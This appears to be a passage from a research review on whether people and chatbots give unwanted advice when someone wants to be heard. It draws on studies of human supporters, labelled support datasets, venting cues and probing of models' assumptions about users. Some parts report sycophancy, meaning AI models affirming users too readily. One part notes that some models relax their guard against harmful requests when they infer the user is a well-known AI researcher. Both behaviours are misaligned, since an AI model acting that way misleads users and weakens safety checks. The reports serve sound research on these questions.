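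Reframing helped even when the listener was also comforting. Among viewers with a warm listener, those who also heard the hopeful view were about one point less upset than those who didn't, both on the day and two days later. Nils and Rimé suggest that comfort may suit the period just after a bad experience, and reframing a later one, when people are more open to changing their minds. Their viewers were open to it within minutes, but a film is surely easier to reconsider than one's own divorce. On this evidence, a helper loses little by listening first, as long as other help can follow. Comfort alone is riskier, particularly when someone goes over the same trouble again and again.

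### The righting reflex

Miller and Rollnick warn counselors that acting on the righting reflex tends to backfire with people who are ambivalent about a change, because when the counselor argues for one side, the client will often defend the other.

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) includes an example conversation for an AI coach to learn from, in which someone has just missed a promotion. The helper suggests asking the boss for feedback, then asking for the reasons, then arranging another talk. The person explains each time why that didn't work or probably wouldn't, and finally says, "I just wish someone would acknowledge how much this sucks."

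Friends seem to give unsolicited advice very often. Feng and Magen had 117 undergraduates write what they would say to friends who complained about something, such as a boring job, but didn't ask for advice. About 71% of the replies contained advice, such as "You should quit," compared with 69% among 70 adults from the general population. In both groups, people advised close friends more often than less close ones, by roughly 12 percentage points. The overall rates may be higher than in ordinary conversation, because participants wrote only one reply and couldn't ask a question and wait for the answer.

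Feng and Magen suggest several reasons why people do this. A friend's distress is uncomfortable to watch, so advice may relieve the helper as much as the friend. Helpers may also take a close friend's complaint as a request for help, or may not notice that they are giving advice. The first reason is unlikely to apply to a chatbot, so chatbots could have the same habit for a different reason.

### Whether men advise and women listen

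In a 2004 paper, Erina MacGeorge and colleagues concluded that men and women are more alike than different in the support they give and in how they respond to it. They had tested the idea that men and women belong to different "cultures" of support, and they called it a myth. Deborah Tannen's 1990 bestseller *You Just Don't Understand* had done much to spread the popular belief that men answer troubles with solutions and women answer them with understanding.

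Newer studies have found that gender makes little or no difference. Feng and Magen found no link between unrequested advice and the gender of either the adviser or the friend, although with 187 participants they could have missed a small one. Kumar and colleagues found that, before any training, women scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than men on a measure of empathic communication that counts unrequested advice as a fault. At that size, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man only about 56% of the time. A chatbot would probably gain very little by guessing from a user's gender whether the user wants advice.

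### The Lend an Ear experiment

Kumar and colleagues collected these scores in an experiment called Lend an Ear, the most detailed study of how ordinary people reply to someone's troubles in text. They asked 968 US adults to offer empathic support in three short conversations each. In every conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o played a character who had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt undervalued at work, learned that a parent had cancer, or lost a parent.

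Kumar and colleagues classed 22% of the participants' messages as "misattuned," meaning that they gave unrequested advice, dismissed the character's feelings or turned the conversation to the participant. Unrequested advice was the most common. One participant, talking to a woman whose mother had just been diagnosed with cancer, told her to take a leave of absence and then described their own trip home in a similar situation. Most participants didn't notice such problems. After 87% of conversations, participants reported showing understanding "quite a bit" or "very much," while GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated them as doing so effectively in only 9%.

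Between conversations, some participants got written feedback from an AI coach, some watched two videos of 57 and 35 seconds, some got both, and some got neither. Compared with no training, the coach reduced advice-giving by 0.57 standard deviations, the videos by 0.56, and the two together by 0.88. After coaching, the participant who had recommended a leave of absence asked a grieving son what he most wished he had told his father. The improvement was incomplete, since the same participant later assured the son that his father wouldn't want him to feel sad.

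Watching a minute and a half of video reduced advice as much as receiving personal feedback did. One of the videos told viewers that they were probably pursuing the wrong goal, and that they should keep a friend company in the feeling instead of trying to cheer them up. If that is enough to change what people write, many of them probably give advice because they think the situation calls for it, and can respond differently.

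GPT-4o played the characters, coached the participants and scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from participants learning what GPT-4o scores highly. Human raters partly supported the scores. When they chose which of two conversations would make a person feel more heard, they agreed with the scores 73% of the time if the conversations were five points apart, but only 51% of the time if they were one point apart.

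Kumar and colleagues also had four models take the participants' role. GPT-4o had a median score of 3 out of 5 for advice-giving, while the newer GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all had a median of 1, the lowest possible. The models' instructions described the exercise as practice in empathic communication, a strong hint about what kind of reply to give. The human participants had much the same hint but often gave advice anyway.

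Kumar and colleagues designed these conversations so that advice was nearly always a mistake. They instructed GPT-4o to play people who wanted to feel heard and understood, and each character's background said so. Emily, a 52-year-old human resources manager who has just lost her job, is tired of cheerful remarks from friends and needs someone "to just get it." So the experiment can't show how often real people in these situations would welcome advice. Someone in Emily's position might well want to know what to ask about severance pay.

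## Signs in a message that show which kind of help is wanted

A real user's message comes without the written background that each Lend an Ear character had, so a chatbot has to rely on the wording and whatever else the user has mentioned. Researchers have measured some of the clues people leave, but many clues are weaker than they look because people can use the same sentence for different purposes.

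### What a sentence does

In linguistics, a dialogue act is what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking, complaining, advising or acknowledging. The idea goes back to philosophers such as John Searle, who treated speaking as a kind of action. Searle described advising as "telling you what is best for you," a phrase quoted in Locher and Limberg's *Introduction* to a collection on advice.

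The grammar of a sentence is a poor guide to what the speaker is doing with it. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but people take it as a request. Searle called this an indirect speech act, in which a speaker performs one act by way of another. The listener sees that the literal question would be pointless and looks for another purpose.

"I don't know what to do anymore" is harder to interpret. A distressed user may be asking for options, just as a tourist who tells a local "I don't know which bus to take" is asking which one to take. But someone who has spent a year caring for a parent with dementia might say it to convey exhaustion, and "anymore" suggests that they have already tried the obvious things. The rest of the message may help show which is meant. A user who describes two options and a deadline is probably asking a question, while one who lists everything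 that has gone wrong since January is more likely lamenting.

### Troubles-telling and service encounters

A whole conversation can also be ambiguous about which kind of help is wanted. In *The rejection of advice* (1981), the conversation analysts Gail Jefferson and John Lee distinguished a "troubles-telling" from a "service encounter." Feo (2012) explains in *Asymmetry in interaction on a men's relationship counselling helpline* that in a troubles-telling, the two people focus on the teller and their experience, and the listener responds with "mm," "yeah" or "Oh my." In a service encounter, they focus on the problem, its properties and how to fix it, much as they would if one had brought the other a broken phone.

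Advice given while someone is describing their troubles turns the listener into an adviser and the teller into someone who needs advice. It also moves the conversation from the person to the problem. Jefferson and Lee found that tellers often reject the advice at this point, which keeps the conversation about them. Even a good suggestion can therefore fail.

Holmes, Toerien and Jackson (2017), in *The interactional bind of "Just [do X]"*, analyze a phone call of this kind. Katharine tells her friend Jenny that her score on the law school admission test was "very bad." Jenny asks how someone else did, then whether Katharine will take the test again. Katharine says no, mentions that she was "hysterical" about the result, and adds that she probably won't go to law school, at least for now. Jenny asks why she doesn't try again, and Katharine says she doesn't know if she could put herself through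 it. Jenny then tells her to "just study differently this time." Holmes and colleagues argue that "just" puts Katharine in a bind, because it makes the solution sound so easy that she should have managed it already.

When a user rejects a suggestion, that is good evidence that it didn't suit them, but weaker evidence that they wanted listening instead. Katharine had already said that she was giving up on law school, so she may have rejected the advice simply because it didn't fit her plans.

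Feo studied 169 calls to MensLine Australia, a helpline for men with relationship problems. Its counselors were supposed to help callers find practical solutions, because the service assumed that men prefer them. When a caller said he was ringing for advice, the counselor accepted that as a reason for the call. When a caller only told his story, the counselor tried to steer him toward coping strategies, and callers routinely resisted. Feo concludes that most of them had rung to talk.

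This is relevant to the user who sends only the coworker story because, at least on this helpline, a story without a request often seems to have come from someone who wanted to talk. But Feo relied on how callers spoke to judge what they wanted, and the helpline's slogan, "talk it over," may have attracted men who wanted to talk.

### What researchers label

Researchers need labeled conversations to train or test a model's ability to recognize such differences. One of the best-known collections is ESConv, which Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. They paired online workers for text chats, one describing a problem and the other trained to offer support. Before writing each message, the supporter chose one of eight strategies. ESConv had 330 citations on Google Scholar by June 2025, according to *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026).

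Another collection, EmpatheticDialogues, contains 24,856 short conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and the other tries to respond with empathy. *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (Welivita and Pu, 2020) sorts the listeners' responses into 15 intents. The table applies ESConv's strategies to the coworker message and gives the closest of the 15 intents.

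| ESConv strategy | In reply to the coworker message | Closest listener intent |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "How did you feel when your manager loved it?" | Questioning |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | "So your coworker presented it and you stayed quiet?" | Acknowledging |
| Reflection of feelings | "I can tell how angry you are." | Acknowledging |
| Self-disclosure | "Someone did that to me in my first job." | Sharing own experience |
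| Affirmation and reassurance | "You'll get through this." | Encouraging or consoling |
| Providing suggestions | "Maybe you could talk to your manager." | Suggesting or advising |
| Information | "Many companies have a process for raising this." | None |
| Others | "I'm glad to help." | None |

An expert hand-labeled a sample of 521 listener sentences from EmpatheticDialogues. Of these, 24% were questions and 22% were acknowledgments, while suggestions and advice together made up less than 7%. That is far below the share in Feng and Magen's experiment, but they counted whole replies instead of sentences. Many of the EmpatheticDialogues situations were also happy ones, and the listeners were told to show empathy.

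Indirect speech acts also complicate labels of this kind. "Have you talked to your manager?" is a question but may also be a suggestion, and "have you" is among the phrases most typical of ESConv's suggestions. Feo describes research on an Australian children's helpline whose counselors were meant to avoid direct advice. One asked a caller whether there was any way to replace something with an eyeliner the caller could afford. ESConv's supporters labeled their own messages, which leaves less guesswork about what they meant. But a message can also combine several strategies. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, count two or more in 17.7% of supporters' turns.

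The people seeking help had no comparable chance to say whether they wanted listening or advice. In a survey before chatting, they picked a type of problem and an emotion, rated the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5, and described what had happened. They also rated the supporter's helpfulness after every two messages, but a high rating doesn't show that they wanted advice. Someone who came to vent may give a suggestion four stars out of politeness, or because it turned out to be useful. Liu and colleagues had also settled much of the question in advance, since their definition of effective support includes providing solutions or suggestions.

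Most other collections have the same gap. AnnoMI, a set of 133 demonstrations of motivational interviewing, has labels for clients as well as therapists, but the client labels record only whether the person is speaking for or against a change. HOPE, a set of counseling transcripts from YouTube, labels each speaker's dialogue acts, which can capture a client's direct request but not an unstated wish. Recent projects have added far more labels of much the same sort. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label ten counseling datasets, with ESConv strategies for counselors' turns and one of 38 emotions for patients' turns. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) coded nearly 100,000 segments from 13 datasets for what the supporter was doing.

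*Effects of Online Self-Disclosure on Social Feedback During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) labeled 2,399 online posts by what the writer was seeking. Emotional support meant sympathy, caring or encouragement, and informational support meant specific information or practical advice. Agreement among the labelers was 0.73 for emotional support and 0.76 for informational support, where 1 would be perfect. So readers can largely agree about what a post seems to ask for, though they could all be wrong in the same way, since the writers never said whether the labels were right.

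### How the same people write when venting and when seeking advice

Chi and colleagues collected 178,858 Reddit posts by 14,040 users, each of whom had posted both in a forum for venting and in a forum for advice. They compared the wording of each user's pooled venting posts with that of the same user's pooled advice posts. This removes stable differences between people, so someone who swears in every post doesn't make venting look more profane than advice-seeking.

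Cohen's *d* measures each difference as the number of standard deviations between the two averages. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| | More common in venting (*d*) | More common in advice-seeking (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "fucking" (2.05), "hate" (1.68), "you" (1.68), "tired" (1.01), "just" (0.99), "why" (0.85) | "advice" (1.97), "should" (1.59), "do" (1.55), "how" (1.19), "what" (0.95), "he" (0.83) |
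| Style and feeling | Signs of anger, depression, anxiety and stress (0.56 to 0.82), all-or-nothing language (0.66), negations (0.22) | Prosocial language (0.41), tentative language (0.34), signs of thinking things through (0.32), politeness (0.22) |
| Topics | Frustration (2.38), hopelessness (1.59), social and political grievances (0.81) | Asking for help (1.10), careers (0.89), romantic relationships (0.70) |

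People who are venting write in absolutes and often address someone as "you," perhaps the person who hurt them. People who want advice hedge more and refer to others as "he" or "she," as they would have to when explaining a situation to a stranger.

These clues don't help much with the two hardest examples so far. The coworker story contains "just," which is more common in venting, but it is about work, and career topics are more common in advice-seeking. "I don't know what to do anymore" contains both "what" and "do," so a program that only counted words would classify it as a request for advice, even when the exhausted caregiver wrote it.

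The clues are also likely to be less useful in a chat than the table suggests. Each user contributed nearly 13 posts on average, and pooling them smooths out a lot of noise that would remain in a single message. Many people vent without swearing. The comparison also includes posts that contain the word "advice", which more or less states what the user wants.

The biggest limitation is still that the forum is used as a proxy for what the poster wants. Chi and colleagues' claim that comparing the same person's posts across forums isolates communicative intent seems too strong. The same person may complain about politics in one forum and ask about a job offer in the other, so some of the difference comes from the subject. Norms also differ between forums, and people may swear more where everyone else does.

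Posting in a venting channel doesn't always make it clear whether the person wants advice. *Understanding #vent Channels on Discord* (2024) describes confusion over whether advice is welcome in these channels on Discord, a chat platform. One participant said that many people "do not respond well, including myself, to unsolicited advice." Other participants enjoyed giving advice and felt frustrated when the person venting was unreceptive.

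### Turning clues into a probability

A clue means little without some idea of how often users want listening and how often they want problem solving. Bayes' rule takes the odds that a user wants listening before seeing the clue and multiplies them by how many times likelier the clue is when a user wants listening than when they want problem solving.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 distressed messages come from people who want advice and 40 from people who only want to vent. A question beginning "Should I" appears in half of the advice-seeking messages (30) and a tenth of the venting ones (4), so it is five times as likely in an advice-seeking message. Seeing that question raises the probability that the person wants advice from 0.6 to 30/34, or about 0.88.

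Suppose that swearing appears in 10% of the advice-seeking messages (6 of 60) and 40% of the venting ones (16 of 40). Of the 22 messages with swearing, 6 are advice-seeking, so the probability that the user wants advice falls to 0.27 when a message contains swearing.

The absence of a clue is also evidence. Of the 66 messages without "Should I," 30 come from people who want advice, a probability of 0.45. For a message with both "Should I" and swearing, the probability would be 0.65 if the two clues are independent among people who want the same kind of help. Real clues often aren't independent. Someone who writes one swear word is likely to write another, so the second and third add very little evidence, but counting all three as separate clues would lower the probability to about 0.02.

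The prior also matters a great deal. If only 30 of the 100 wanted advice, "Should I" would raise the probability to 0.68 instead of 0.88. Feo's callers suggest a low prior. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a request in nearly every "expressing" conversation they read in full, which suggests a high one. The right prior probably differs between a companion app and a general assistant, and between the first message and the fifth.

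Most clues in the Reddit data are also much weaker than the ones in this example. Tentative language had a *d* of 0.34. Even if that held for single posts, and the scores followed a bell curve, a post one standard deviation more tentative than the midpoint between the two groups would multiply the odds that its writer was seeking advice by only about 1.4, moving the probability from 0.6 to 0.68. A model would need many such clues, and would have to allow for the overlap between them, before it could be confident.

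The example also treats wanting advice and wanting to vent as alternatives. Shu and colleagues found that anxious people valued advice and comfort about equally, so a 0.88 probability that someone wants advice is weak evidence of whether they also want sympathy. How a chatbot should act on that probability depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### Hard cases

People who vent often ask questions they don't want answered. "Why do I even bother?" calls for a reply, but probably not a list of reasons. In the Reddit data, "why" is more common in venting, while "how" and "what" are more common in advice-seeking, so the question word may be a better clue than the fact that the user asked a question. There are exceptions, since "What kind of person does that?" can be venting even though it begins with "what", and "Why does my manager never notice my work?" could be a sincere request for an explanation.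 It can help to consider whether any answer would let the user do something differently, though some people who ask rhetorical questions would still welcome a real answer.

A practical question can conceal grief. Someone might ask, "How do I cancel my dad's phone contract? He died on Tuesday." Nearly every clue suggests that the user wants information, and they very likely do. A model would be wrong to conclude from the death that they really wanted to talk, since they may have a dozen such calls to make that afternoon. But the wording gives almost no evidence about whether they also want to talk. They may want only the steps, or they may have asked about the phone contract because it was the one part of the week they could put into words.

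What a user wants can also change during a conversation. After describing how upset she was, Katharine said that she felt better and that the next question was what to do the following year. She could have been open to advice at that point, though not about retaking the test. A model that keeps adding up clues as though the user's wish were fixed will give old messages too much weight. Suppose, again for illustration, that the probability of wanting advice is 0.27 and that one user in five switches wishes between messages. Before reading the next message, the model should move its estimate to 0.36 (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.2). If the user then asks "So what would you say to the manager?", that question should easily outweigh the earlier swearing.

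Human supporters seem to adjust more often than chatbots. Ting and colleagues sorted supporters' behavior into eight roles, such as affirming, reflecting and directing. Human supporters changed roles from one turn to the next 62% of the time, compared with 36% for AI supporters talking with people. These conversations came from different datasets, and a switch from reflecting to affirming doesn't necessarily mean that the person wanted a different kind of help. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that chatbots may settle into one way of responding.

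People differ in how directly they ask. The psychologist Heejung Kim and colleagues have found that Asian Americans ask others for support less explicitly than European Americans do, partly because they worry about straining the relationship. Stigma can have a similar effect. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) cites a study in which stigma influenced how directly people sought support.

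In the invented example, a message without "Should I" had a 0.45 chance of coming from someone who wanted advice. Among people who ask less directly, perhaps only a fifth of those wanting advice would use such a question. If people who were venting used it as rarely as before, its absence would lower the probability only slightly, to 0.57. A model that learned these signs from more direct writers would therefore underestimate how often these users want advice. Guessing a user's culture from a name or phrase would be a poor solution, because people within any culture vary widely. The difference in directness may also be smaller with a chatbot, since the user has no relationship with it to strain.

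## What models assume the user is looking for

A chatbot has to answer the coworker story as soon as it arrives, even if the signs of what the user wants are unreliable. Its reply shows how much comfort and advice it gave but not why. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their assumptions about what the user wanted. They were studying social sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm people too readily when they ask things like "am I in the wrong?" They suspected that models do this because they underestimate how often people want information instead of reassurance. They use "assumption" as shorthand and don't claim that models have beliefs.

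### Asking the model

Cheng and colleagues call their method Verbalized Assumptions. In the open-ended version, they prompt the model to "infer your top three possible mental models of User A," give each a name, description and probability, and then write its reply. For a user who felt left out because a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave a probability of 0.5 to "Hurt and Seeking Validation," 0.3 to "Confused and Seeking Explanation" and 0.2 to "Angry and Seeking Empathy."

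In the structured version, the model scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. Five are kinds of support the user may be seeking: emotional support, companionship, belonging, information and guidance, and tangible help. The other four are how much the user wants validation, how much they want an objective view, how right they are, and whether they know more about the situation than the model does. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a model can rate someone as wanting both comfort and advice.

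Three of the six sets of messages in the study were personal: requests for advice, posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole whose writers were in the wrong, and messages about conflicts with other people. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open-ended answers to these messages, appearing in 12% to 16% of answers. GPT-4o used it in 28% of its answers to the Reddit posts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 27%. For a sample of general chatbot use, the most common phrase was "creative writing."

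Even the most frequent phrase was missing from most responses, although some probably expressed the same idea in other words. Each response also described three possible users, so the phrase may refer to the one the model thought least likely. The structured scores, averaged across models, are more informative.

| Messages | Emotional support | Validation | Information and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
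| Requests for personal advice | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Reddit posts asking who was in the wrong | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Messages about conflicts | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| General chatbot use | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.74 |

Models mostly assumed that users in the three personal sets wanted information as well as comfort or validation. They scored the wish for information higher in two of the sets and only slightly lower in the third.

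Other readers largely agreed with the models about which messages sought emotional support. Three people scored each of 90 messages on the same dimensions. Given one message that these annotators thought sought emotional support and one that they thought didn't, the three strongest models would score the first one higher about nine times in ten. For tangible help, they would do so only about six times in ten. The annotators hadn't written the messages, so they could also have misjudged what the writers wanted.

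The scores can also drift as a conversation goes on. In 180 simulated conversations, all the models gave the user increasingly high scores for wanting emotional support and companionship, while GPT-4o and Gemini gave increasingly low scores for wanting information. The simulated user was designed to be curious and suggestible, which may explain some of the drift.

### Linear probes and steering

A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list at each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from those numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

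score = v · h + b

Here h is the list of activations averaged over the message, v is the list of weights, and b is the constant. Researchers train a probe by finding the weights that best predict scores they already have. Suppose a toy model had only two activations, which averaged 0.4 and 0.9 over the coworker story. If the weights for emotional support were 0.5 and 0.6 and the constant were zero, the probe would predict a score of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.74.

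Cheng and colleagues trained probes on the activations of two Llama models, using about 8,000 messages that models had scored. On the larger Llama, the probes explained 64% of the variation in the scores on average, and 91% for emotional support. This shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it when it writes a reply.

Steering tests this by changing the activations while the model writes. The researchers add a multiple of the probe's weights, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength and direction of the change. In the toy example, an α of −1 would move the activations to −0.1 and 0.3 and lower the predicted score from 0.74 to 0.13. If the reply also becomes less comforting, the direction the probe found has some influence on what the model writes.

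A judge model scored the steered replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of social sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, being indirect, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. Steering toward emotional support made replies more validating with every probe for that dimension, while steering toward information and guidance made them less validating. Replies also became more indirect as the researchers strengthened the assumptions they had expected to increase sycophancy. Acceptance of the user's framing changed only a little. Cheng and colleagues report these results mainly as rank correlations, many close to 1 or −1, which measure how consistently the scores rose or fell with steering but not by how much.

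Steering lowered a reward model's score for the replies' overall quality by at most about 10% within the range used, compared with more than 50% when steering with probes trained on sycophancy itself.

Cheng and colleagues expected that steering a model to assume the user wants an objective view would reduce sycophancy, but it had the opposite effect, making replies more indirect. They suggest that less objective replies are more opinionated and therefore more direct. That is plausible, since a balanced list of considerations is neither opinionated nor direct, unlike "Tell your manager tomorrow." They then left this assumption out when they analyzed the ones meant to reduce sycophancy, which is understandable but makes the results appear to fit the original prediction better than they did.

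### What people expect from an AI

To explain why models might lean toward reassurance, Cheng and colleagues tested whether people expect different things from an AI than from another person. They used 50 questions from r/AmITheAsshole and 48 pairs of questions that GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked. In each pair, one question seeks reassurance ("This headache is probably nothing, right?") and the other seeks information about the same situation, such as which symptoms would distinguish a harmless headache from a worrying one.

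In one task, crowdworkers answered "What kind of support is the asker primarily seeking?" In the other, they imagined asking an AI system the asker's question and chose the kind of support they would primarily expect. The options in both tasks were informational support, esteem support (such as reassurance or encouragement) and emotional support. Three people labeled each question. The table gives the share of answers that were "informational support."

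| Questions | What the asker is seeking | What people would expect from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written to seek reassurance | 6% | 42% |
| Written to seek information | 80% | 77% |
| From r/AmITheAsshole | 32% | 46% |

The share choosing esteem or emotional support fell from 94% to 58% for the reassurance-seeking questions and from 68% to 54% for the Reddit ones. Both drops were statistically significant. For the reassurance-seeking questions, most of the drop was in esteem support, which fell from 65% to 36%, while emotional support fell from 29% to 21%. The distinction matters for listening because someone who tells a chatbot about a painful day is more likely to want understanding than to be told their headache isn't serious.

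The two tasks also measured different things. A person can want reassurance and still expect facts because a machine is answering, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that expectations may not match preferences. In a better-matched follow-up, people scored 90 messages on all nine dimensions, each described either as a "message" or as a "user message to an AI." They again gave higher scores for information and tangible help when the message was described as being to an AI. This makes it more likely that the difference is real, even if the gap between 94% and 58% exaggerates it.

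If models learn how to respond from conversations between people, they could easily offer too much comfort. Among friends, "This headache is probably nothing, right?" is usually a request for reassurance. A model that has learned this might soothe a user who expected to hear which symptoms to watch for. Cheng and colleagues think this is why models so often assume that users want validation, but it is still a hypothesis because they didn't vary what the models learned from.

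A model that imitates people would presumably also learn the opposite habit of giving unrequested advice, since Feng and Magen found that people often advise friends who haven't asked. In the AI task, people still chose esteem or emotional support more than half the time for the reassurance-seeking and Reddit questions, so a model that stopped offering comfort altogether would disappoint most of them.

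### Too much comfort and too much advice

The finding that models give too much comfort is compatible with the complaint that they give advice to people who only wanted to be heard, partly because the evidence comes from different messages. Many of the personal messages that Cheng and colleagues used ask for advice or a verdict, so a model that errs is likely to give too much comfort. Ariel and Laban look for unrequested advice in scenarios where the person asked for emotional support, so the likely error there is too much advice.

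Ariel and Laban also test whether models offer comfort in place of needed help. In their example, a frightened user who has lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A reply that recommends taking time to process the news and calling friends omits the most urgent step, which is to file for unemployment that day because claims take two to three weeks. Some models, including Llama 3 8B, often failed in both ways.

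Even without misjudging anyone in particular, a model that gave every distressed user the same mixture of sympathy and suggestions would give too much sympathy to people who wanted a plan and too many suggestions to people who wanted sympathy. Chi and colleagues found signs of a standard mixture in GPT-5.6. Three comforting behaviors, such as validating feelings, each appeared in 80% to 93% of its replies to Reddit posts, and three behaviors that offered another way of seeing things each appeared in 68% to 85%.

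But GPT-5.6 did adjust the mixture. Its replies to venting posts were 0.58 standard deviations more comforting than its replies to advice-seeking posts, even though the posts didn't contain words such as "venting" or "advice". The model was responding to some other difference, perhaps only the stronger feelings in the venting posts. Advice wasn't one of the nine behaviors that Chi and colleagues scored, so the study doesn't show whether the model also advised less when people were venting.

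The conflict also comes partly from how researchers score replies. The judge in Cheng and colleagues' study rates how validating a reply is regardless of what else it contains, so "That must have been awful, and here are five things to do" could score high. Phrases such as "You might want to try" raise the indirectness score, so a reply can score as very indirect and still be almost all advice. If a chatbot answered the coworker story with sympathy and a five-step plan, a researcher might count the reply as too validating, and the user might complain about the plan.

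In Ariel and Laban's study, two people scored 80 replies from eight models to complex requests that put little social pressure on the model to agree. They counted 28 replies as sycophantic, meaning that the reply validated the user, accepted the user's framing or endorsed the user's conduct. Of those, 25 also gave the practical substance the user had asked for.

A model may also infer one wish and act on another. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested something similar with short stories. Some questions were about a character's mental state, and others were about what the character would do as a result. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the mental state questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behavior questions. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right. When the prompt included a reminder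 of the character's mental state, the behavior score rose to 63.2%.

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and predicting what a character will do is different from choosing how to reply to someone. Still, the result makes it more believable that a model could recognize that a user wants to be heard and offer a plan anyway. This explanation fits best when a user writes "I just need to vent," because the model has almost nothing to infer.

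When the user sends only the story, the explanations are harder to tell apart. Ariel and Laban think misjudging whether a user wants information or support is a plausible cause of the failures they measured, but they didn't ask the models what they had assumed. Cheng and colleagues asked, but didn't measure how much advice the replies contained. A study could do both, using messages whose writers had said what they wanted, and could show whether unwanted advice usually results from a wrong guess about what the user wants.

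### How further training changed the assumptions

If models get these assumptions from training, further training should be able to change them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson tested this in *Social Priors* (2026), using Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model. They generated four sets of about 12,000 documents, such as news articles, research papers and forum threads, describing how people use AI assistants. The sets covered the same tasks but gave users different motives: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or just getting the task done. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each set, then asked them Cheng and colleagues' questions about 300 requests for advice.

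The original model described the user as seeking validation or reassurance in 27% of cases. Training on documents about users' motives lowered this to 10% when the motive was helping others, 12% when it was either personal goals or task completion, and 17% when it was exploitation. The assumption is therefore fairly easy to change. But none of the four sets of documents was about whether users want comfort, so some of the drop may come from training on documents of this kind, whatever motive they describe.

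The content of the documents had a clearer effect on what the models said about users' motives. The model trained on documents about exploitation mentioned manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage in 36% of cases, compared with 8% or less for the original and the other versions. One user didn't feel like helping her husband negotiate the price of a car repair after months of doing things for him. The original model described her as feeling unappreciated, but the version trained on exploitation said she was using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage." That version also gave the least sycophantic replies, so less comforting replies don't always come from a better understanding of the user.

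Later models may learn from the reports that AI companies publish on chatbot use. In a separate test, documents about exploitation changed the model's assumptions about users in general, even when they made up only 1% of the training text. Ordinary reports are far less one-sided than these documents, so they probably affect models' assumptions less.

### Whether a stated assumption is the one a model uses

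Further training could also remove the correlation between a model's stated assumption about a user and how it replies. The original Qwen model's replies tended to be more validating when its stated assumption was that the user wanted validation, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation was between 0.15 and 0.35 for three of the trained versions. The version trained on exploitation still stated an assumption about what the user wanted, but the correlation fell to about zero (−0.02).

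When a model is asked what it assumes the user wants, its answer may be a plausible story made up on the spot. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, conversation alone can't distinguish such stories from genuine introspection. To get around this, the researchers inserted the activations for known concepts into models and found that the models could sometimes detect and name those concepts. Models therefore seem to have some ability to report on their internal states, but it is too unreliable for any one report to be accepted without checking.

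Cheng and colleagues' probes are better evidence than the statements, because changing the activations changed the replies. But the probes may not detect a model's own assumptions. Probes trained to predict Gemini's scores from Llama 70B's activations were almost as accurate as probes trained on Llama's own scores (0.81 against 0.85, where 0.5 is chance). Llama presumably wasn't using Gemini's assumptions, so both models were probably responding to the same features of a message, such as words for distress. Cheng and colleagues accept that steering may act on language that tends to accompany an assumption, rather than on the assumption itself.

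If the probes found the assumptions that models report, steering with them should also change the reports. Steering moved the reports in the expected direction for 17 of the 27 probes in the larger Llama, but for only 15 of 36 in the smaller one. The smaller model's activations also predicted the larger model's scores better than its own, so its reports seem to be a particularly poor guide to the information it had extracted from the message.

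Asking models to state their assumptions can also change their replies. When models did this in the structured format before replying (for example, "validation seeking: 0.8"), their replies were sometimes more sycophantic than usual.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that some recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher. Inferring what a user wants may work differently from inferring who the user is. Cheng and colleagues' evidence on what models assume users want comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. It supports using a model's stated assumptions to predict how comforting its replies will be across many messages, but it is much weaker evidence about any single reply or about whether a reply will contain advice.

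## How often models advise when listening was wanted

The direct way to find out how often chatbots give unwanted advice would be to ask users after each reply whether they had wanted any. Researchers have mostly used indirect methods. Some compare chatbots with therapists, while others write prompts that they think call for listening and see how models respond.

### Early comparisons with therapists

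*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared four language models with human therapists, using a system called BOLT. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old. Acting as therapists, they either wrote the next reply in a transcript of a real session or held a whole conversation with a simulated client. A classifier built on a GPT model labeled the techniques in each reply, choosing from 13 that included reflecting an emotion, asking about an experience and problem solving.

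The human sessions were 259 examples of motivational interviewing that earlier researchers had rated as high or low quality. GPT-4 used problem solving 31.9 percentage points more often than the average therapist. The smaller Llama 2 model, which used it least, still exceeded the average by 8.5 points, nearly twice the 4.6-point gap for therapists in the low-quality sessions.

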